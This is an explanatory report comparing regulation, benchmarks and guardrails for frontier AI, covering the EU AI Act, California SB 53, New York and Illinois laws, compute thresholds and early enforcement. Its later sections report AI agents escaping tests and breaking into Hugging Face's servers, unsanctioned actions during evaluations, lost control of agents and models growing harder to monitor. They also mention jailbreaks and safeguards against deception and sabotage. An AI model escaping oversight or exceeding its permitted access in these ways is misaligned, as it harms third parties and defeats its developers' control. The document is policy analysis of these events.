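# Regulation, benchmarks and guardrails: how three ways of governing advanced AI work, fail and compare

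## What the three tools are and where each one acts

Regulation, benchmarks and guardrails are tools that governments and companies use to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. Regulation consists of legal duties that bind the developers of those models and that a public authority can enforce. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models. A guardrail is a technical measure that prevents, blocks or detects harmful behaviour by a model or its users.

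The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write code and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrow one might only play chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its examples. Lawmakers need a more measurable criterion than "most capable", so they usually use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The largest training runs probably passed that threshold in 2025, according to a law-firm summary of the same review, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026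 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

California's line comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The full text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also names three harms: a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight; and a model evading the control of its developer or user. The Act treats such a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

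The evidence for these harms is uneven. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but they used only evidence published before December 2025.

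### How developers make a frontier model, and who decides

A developer starts by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet, then cleans and filters it and removes duplicates. Decisions about safety begin at this stage, because a model trained on virology papers may be better able to help with harmful biology. In pre-training, the developer runs the data through a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical connection strengths called weights. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so only a few companies can afford to build one.

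Pre-training produces a base model with a broad store of information. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. In the main method, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The developer therefore has a large say in what counts as a good answer and which requests the model should refuse. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their own specifications.

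Engineers next build the model into a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and software for processing content. Some guardrails are in the model's weights and others are in the surrounding software, so anyone who gets hold of the bare model gets it without the software guardrails.

Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Any structured test of a model is called an evaluation. Benchmarks are evaluations, and so is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weak points. Unless a law requires otherwise, the developer picks the tests and decides whether outsiders take part and how much to publish, usually in a document called a model card or system card.

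A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, perhaps to a small group first. It then continues to monitor how people use the model, updates the system and closes the accounts of criminals. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall published weights, and each downloader decides which guardrails to keep. A developer can also use a model inside the company, where outsiders see very little of it.

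At almost every step, then, the person deciding works for the developer. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. In *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), its survey of the options for governing AI, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center observed that the private sector holds most of the knowledge about the technology and that governments often lack the expertise to design and enforce a new regime.

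### One example of each tool

California's SB 53 can serve as an example of regulation. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. If a company breaks its framework, California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

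This is a light form of regulation. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, regulation in 2024 ranged from the largely hands-off approach of the United States to command-and-control rules in China. The European Union was in between, with officials and companies working out the response together as problems appeared.

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. A tester puts every question to the model, checks the answers against a key and reports the percentage correct. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now score over 80% on GPQA questions. Because every model faces the same questions under the same scoring rule, anyone can compare this year's model with last year's, or one company's with another's. But the score only measures how well a model answers science questions. Developers run separate evaluations of harmful capabilities to help assess whether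 a novice could build a weapon with the model's help.

A common guardrail is the content filter. A classifier (a separate model that flags or blocks text it rates as harmful) can check a user's request before it reaches the main model. If the request passes, a classifier can also check the main model's answer before the user receives it. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. Other guardrails act elsewhere, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by blocking an AI agent's access to systems it shouldn't use.

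### Five links between a danger and its prevention

Suppose a new model can coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A law gives the developer a duty, backed by a penalty, but the model's answers stay the same unless somebody at the company changes something. A good test gives the developer, and perhaps a regulator, grounds to worry, but it doesn't change the answers either. A filter stops the coaching, at least for users who cannot get round it. But without a test, nobody knows whether the filter covers the right danger, and without a law, the company may switch it off when it slows the product down or annoys paying customers.

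Preventing the harm, and continuing to prevent it, requires five things: a rule or policy that covers the developer and the model, someone who detects the danger, a decision in response, a barrier, and consequences for whoever is responsible for a breach.

| Link | Regulation | Benchmark | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** a rule or policy applies to this developer and this model | Supplies it, often through a compute threshold (the amount of training compute above which duties apply) | Can help to sort models into legal classes | Does not supply it |
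| **Detection:** somebody finds the dangerous ability or behaviour | Can order tests and incident reports | Supplies it, for abilities that its tasks capture | Supplies part of it: monitoring can flag misuse by live users |
| **Decision:** somebody with authority acts on the finding | Can require a review before release | Informs it | Does not supply it |
| **Barrier:** something stops the model or the user | Can require one | Does not supply it | Supplies it |
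| **Consequence:** a breach costs the responsible party something | Supplies it, as a legal penalty | Does not supply it | Supplies part of it: the developer can close a misuser's account |

None of the tools supplies the decision. People make it: usually the developer's executives, or officials where a law gives them the power.

The table also makes regulation look slightly stronger than it is, because it shows what regulation can require, which may be more than a given law does require. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it defines its thresholds for dangerous capability, how it assesses models against them and what mitigations it applies. It must also describe how it reviews all this when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The Act fixes coverage and consequence but leaves the developer to choose the tests, thresholds and safeguards.

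A gap at any point can make the rest ineffective. A filter may miss a danger that nobody tested for, and a penalty deters little if the authorities never learn of the breach.

### When a score has consequences

A benchmark does not by itself restrict what developers do. If a model scores very high on a test of hazardous knowledge, its developer is still free to release it unless a law or company policy attaches a consequence to the score.

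Under the European Union's AI Act, a benchmark result can help move a company from a lighter set of duties to a heavier one. Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, and "indicators and benchmarks" are among the permitted ways to establish this. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act), also on the firm's site, adds that benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold. The provider of a model in this class must notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

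Companies can do the same through their own policies. Bengio and colleagues' survey of safety frameworks records that xAI sets its risk thresholds by scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Another developer, Magic, wrote numerical benchmark thresholds into its policy. If a model crosses one, the policy requires Magic either to run dangerous-capability evaluations and strengthen protections, or to halt development. The company chooses what happens when a threshold is crossed, and no authority can enforce that choice unless a law backs the policy.

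### Binding and voluntary use

A measure is binding when a public authority can penalise the developer for leaving it out, and voluntary when the developer can drop it without legal consequences. Regulation is binding by definition. Benchmarks and guardrails can be either, and the same software can move from one category to the other without any change to its code. For example, a content filter that a company installs to protect its reputation is voluntary. But if the company is a large frontier developer and promises the filter in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the Attorney General can go to court if the filter is missing.

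Most of what developers do about risk is still voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers pledged to publish safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Voluntary measures can still be serious. In 2025, such policies led developers to add extra safeguards over concerns about biological weapons. But a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and few outsiders have been able to check compliance with the newer frameworks.

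Some arrangements fall between the two. Companies can choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help them meet binding duties under the AI Act. Under SB 53, the developer chooses the content of its framework, and the state can punish it for departing from that framework. According to the text in AGORA, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't need anyone's permission.

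## Which developers the law covers and what it requires

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier models, and all four use training compute to decide who is covered. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois copied that figure and California's revenue test of $500 million.

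### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of data behind it can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

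Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^25 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13), which is the EU's threshold. Training a model with one trillion parameters on the same data takes about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model that can generate language is general-purpose. A model with one billion parameters would reach that threshold on the same data.

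Developers usually increase training data along with model size. Doubling both quadruples training compute, so a model at the EU's threshold would pass California's in fewer than two such doublings.

The rule of thumb covers only pre-training, but SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Suppose a developer uses about 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model with 900 billion parameters on the same 16.7 trillion tokens. If it then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model under SB 53.

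Outsiders often have to guess at these inputs because many developers keep them secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) relied on third parties' estimates of training compute to determine which countries host a frontier developer. By those estimates, neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model above California's threshold by the end of July 2026.

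### What happens at the threshold

In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a provider must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so. A provider that argues its model is an exception must base its case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

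The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date.

California has no such flexibility. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53, however dangerous it is. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but the Legislature has to pass any change.

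The revenue test splits developers above the 10^26 threshold into two tiers. All of them must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The Legislature explained in the Act's opening findings, archived by AGORA, that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

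But a start-up with enough money from investors could train a model above 10^26 operations before it had any revenue, and would then owe only the lighter duties. The civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up couldn't be fined under them for breaching even those duties. New York's main penalty clause has the same limit.

### The duties compared

The table sets out what each law asks of the developers in its top tier.

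| Law | Risk assessment | Outside testing | Publication | Incident reports | Audits | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, Articles 51 to 55, with the Code of Practice | Test the model adversarially; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Article 55 does not specify who runs the tests | Summary of training content; safety information goes to officials in confidence | To the AI Office "without undue delay" | No yearly audit | 2 August 2025 |
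| **California SB 53** | Assess catastrophic risk under the developer's own framework | Describe the approach to it, and how far outsiders took part | Framework; transparency report by the day of release | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | As in California | As in California | As in California | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | 1 January 2027 |
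| **Illinois SB 315** | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus the audit report | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly, by an independent third party | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU regulates the model itself most closely. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the systemic risks it finds, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The three state laws instead require a large developer to follow its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still comply fully.

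The EU's rules also cover a wider range of harms. Systemic risk includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, whereas SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which must meet a high minimum for casualties or damage.

The term "systemic risk" is too broad, however, for an engineer to know which test to run, and the Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Under Article 55, a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

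It is disputed whether these duties improve models sold outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that they may not, because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and prepare the fuller risk documents only for European customers. But they also cite a study which found that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Since customising a model for each market is expensive, signatories would then use the same measures in every country. This second argument is stronger for a mitigation trained into the weights than for a filter, which a company can switch on by region.

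New York's law follows California's closely, often word for word. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it happened. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. New York can therefore tighten at least its disclosure requirements without a new statute.

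The Illinois Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo independent third-party safety audits of their frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first law to do so, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

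Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the one the governor signed, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can have no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

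This is better than asking a company whether it kept its own promises, but the auditor only checks compliance with the Act and could give a clean report to a company that faithfully followed a poor framework.

California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions. The firm says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, but California's Act already requires such a channel, so the two states differ less than the firm suggests.

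Elsewhere, few binding rules apply to the companies that build the models. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required a model developer to evaluate its model.

### Which laws can stop a release

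None of the four laws requires a developer to get official approval that a model is safe before releasing it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting officials stop a release, because Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. But the provider can release the model first, so the Commission is more likely to end a release than to prevent one.

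In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the required contents are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, with nothing about what the model can do. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial compared with the cost of training. The engrossed Illinois bill would impose a similar filing rule starting in 2027.

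California's law is a disclosure law. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, but the law doesn't require anyone to read the report before release. The developer can meet the requirement with the system card it would have published anyway.

A disclosure law may still delay a release indirectly, if the company has committed in its framework to a safeguard that isn't ready. How much the law restrains the company this way depends on what the company chose to promise.

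### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Lawmakers chose training compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was the more capable model, but a ranking by training compute would put it below GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains.

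Compute used after training is a bigger problem, because none of these thresholds includes it. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a 100-billion-parameter model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it uses about 2 × 10^18 operations, or one five-millionth of the EU's threshold. A customer could afford this for a single important problem, and the model's legal status would not change.

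*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that does more computation when answering. The figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. If they are even roughly right, a model trained with a tenth of the computation set by the EU's threshold could match the capability of one trained at California's threshold.

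Ansari also summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could deliberately stay below a threshold. Besides using more compute when the model runs, it could fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a trained model into a larger one. Californian law limits the fine-tuning route by counting later training together with the original run. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the EU has dealt with a related problem by treating a smaller, more efficient model as general-purpose if the larger model it came from was.

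One response is to regulate the compute used to run models as well as the compute used to train them. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production. None was rated able to withstand a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Checking individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run does.

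### Models that never reach the market

A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. The American laws cover some of this internal use. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must address the risks of internal use in its framework, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public doesn't see these summaries.

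The duty to report incidents is narrower. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception to get around its developer's monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke out of a test and into another company's servers. Gomez and colleagues, in a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that developers also have no duty to report near misses, and that there is no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

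This became a practical matter in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents acting against real systems and people during tests. OpenAI's account was about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs.

Whether the EU's Act covers a model in that position is disputed. In a Commission official's view, the Act applies once a model under test escapes and affects the EU market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the contrary reading that the Act regulates only models that a provider has placed on the EU market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8)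 also puts such work outside the Act's scope.

The lawyers have the better case on the wording when a model has not yet been sold. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and a developer whose agent breaks out of a test has not made it available to anyone. Even if the agent causes an accident in Europe, that is hard to describe as placing it on the market.

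Article 55 of the Act gives the official's view some support, because it includes risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission's guidance also narrows another exception, for models used purely for internal processes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can be covered when a company uses it internally in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the internal-use exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. These passages support the official's view most when a company already relies on the model in its business, and least when the model is a research prototype, which has its own exclusion.

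If the lawyers are right, the EU's duties might not cover a developer's most capable model when its behaviour is least understood. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

### Why lawmakers still count compute

Despite these faults, training compute has a practical advantage over any test of capability because a developer knows the figure early. A company must reserve chips and money before a large training run, and the AI Act's recitals rely on this, as Pinsent Masons points out. A capability test needs a model and skilled people, and the developer may dispute the result. A compute threshold takes almost no effort to apply, and a small company can see in advance that it has nothing to do.

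SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to look for a simple test that outsiders can verify and that tells developers before training whether the law will cover them. Training compute is a simple test that developers can apply in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify as long as companies keep their model sizes and data secret.

Researchers disagree mostly about how much weight to give the compute threshold. Ansari cites Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and Pistillo and colleagues, who defend thresholds as practical if regulators add capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful for an initial screening. That seems right, because a first filter only has to pick out a manageable number of models for closer examination, which it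 can do without measuring danger accurately.

On this view the EU has made better use of compute than the states have. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the provider can argue for its exclusion, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that the threshold missed. The state laws have no later step for correcting such mistakes.

### Export controls on chips

Governments can also restrict access to the hardware that developers need. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has repeatedly revised the rules. These controls limit the compute a developer has for training and running models, but unlike the laws above, they don't require it to test a model, publish a framework or report an incident. They can slow companies beyond the reach of Californian and European regulators, but they slow careful companies as much as reckless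 ones. Like compute thresholds, they become less effective as efficiency improves, because developers can do more with the chips they already have. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable, efficient open-weight models have made control through such chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a few large cloud providers.

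## How the law is enforced and what enforcement has achieved

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not fined any developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and California had not announced any penalty under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. But regulators had sent formal questions to dozens of companies, and California had sued OpenAI under older laws.

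### From an information request to a fine

The Commission's AI Office normally starts by asking the provider for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and any other information needed to show that the provider complies. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

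If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. If the evaluation reveals a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can ask the provider for corrective measures, such as a stronger safeguard. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

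The heaviest sanction is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission doesn't have to go through all the earlier steps first. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. It would then only have to prove that conduct, which is much easier than proving that a company assessed a new kind of risk badly.

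### The Commission's first four months

The duties applied to providers for a year before the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw the supervision from the companies' side.

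The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

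Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to a Mondaq briefing, companies don't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but model providers can be fined up to 3% of turnover for ignoring a request. Model providers would therefore be unwise to assume from the title that a reply is optional.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products have a statutory right to complain about its provider. A well-documented complaint could give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

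In the autumn the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek dates the replies to 24 November.

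In early December, Bloomberg quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some newspapers had already called this an investigation in October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts some research. The companies would probably contest that reading. A case would also create political problems for the EU, because President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms.

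Four months is too short a time to judge the EU's enforcement by its lack of fines. The Commission has shown that it will use the first of its powers, but it has not announced an evaluation of its own, a corrective order or a market restriction, so those powers remain untested.

### How much regulators can find out for themselves

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a single part of that model's safeguards, which is roughly two years of full-time work for one person. A unit of 36 could do that much testing for a few models a year, but it could hardly repeat every developer's full programme of tests.

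It may not need to. According to the same document, the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours of manual work to find a jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) that worked across a range of harmful cyber requests. A small, skilled team can therefore check a developer's most important claims if it has access to the model.

Until August 2026 the Commission had to rely on goodwill for that access. In May, OpenAI offered to let it use a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but that the talks had not reached the question of access. The UK institute, which has no comparable regulatory powers, had already tested Mythos. The Commission can now back a request for access with the threat of a fine. That should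 help most with models it already knows about.

Finding out about incidents is harder. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). An incident report can only be as complete as the developer's own monitoring, and a fine for late reporting would not fix poor monitoring. Her remarks do not prove that a company broke its duty to report.

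California depends on developers in much the same way. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). But OpenAI supplied his office's count of more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing.

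### The first dispute under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. OpenAI said the rating was a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "High" threshold.

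The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore state law.

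OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It based its defence on a note near the end of the system card, which said the company had recently noticed an ambiguity in its framework. According to the note, the wording could suggest that a High cyber rating alone required the safeguards for internal use, but OpenAI had meant to require them only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and concluded that the safeguards were not required.

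But OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, including a benchmark called TerminalBench, and on its experts' judgement. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks, and a US government testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

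OpenAI's defence depended entirely on the disputed requirement not applying, because it did not claim to have met the requirement in some other way. It acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was not in real time, and so would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

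The critics' strongest point is about timing. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have amended its safety framework without anyone's permission when it noticed the problem. Instead, it published its interpretation alongside the model and promised to clarify the wording later.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has since announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, so nobody with legal authority has decided which reading is correct.

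The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan's follow-up article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in makes the question of internal safeguards harder to avoid, because OpenAI's own reading required them once a model had both abilities. It does not show that OpenAI was wrong in February, since the models involved were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

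Johnston also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's top level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But he conceded that this could be disputed, because the threshold refers to attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this.

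### Enforcing a text that the company wrote

SB 53 gives companies a reason to make vague safety commitments, because specific ones carry more legal risk. A breach is easy to prove when a developer has promised a named safeguard at a measurable threshold. If it has promised "appropriate" measures for models with "significant" autonomy, the state must first establish what those words mean, and the company has far more technical expertise to draw on in that argument.

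The developer's choice of tests also matters. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's safeguards depended on an ability that OpenAI assessed with proxies it had chosen. Even at a company acting in good faith, people have an incentive to conclude that the threshold has not been reached when the evidence is unclear and a release is due.

Defenders of this kind of law can reply that company frameworks adapt faster than statutes. Technical thresholds written into law in 2025 might have measured the wrong abilities by the time of the Hugging Face attack. A developer can revise its framework as soon as its researchers discover a new risk, and it knows more about its models than legislators do. Even by Johnston's description, SB 53 demands little of developers, who must adopt a plan, communicate honestly about it, change it as needed and not violate it.

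This is a good argument for letting companies draft the frameworks, but a weaker one for letting them decide what an unclear passage means once a dispute has begun. Courts can read ambiguous wording in a contract against the party that wrote it. They could treat safety frameworks similarly, which would give developers a reason to write clearly and fix ambiguities early. A regulator could achieve something similar by asking for clarification before a release, although SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait for an answer.

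### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

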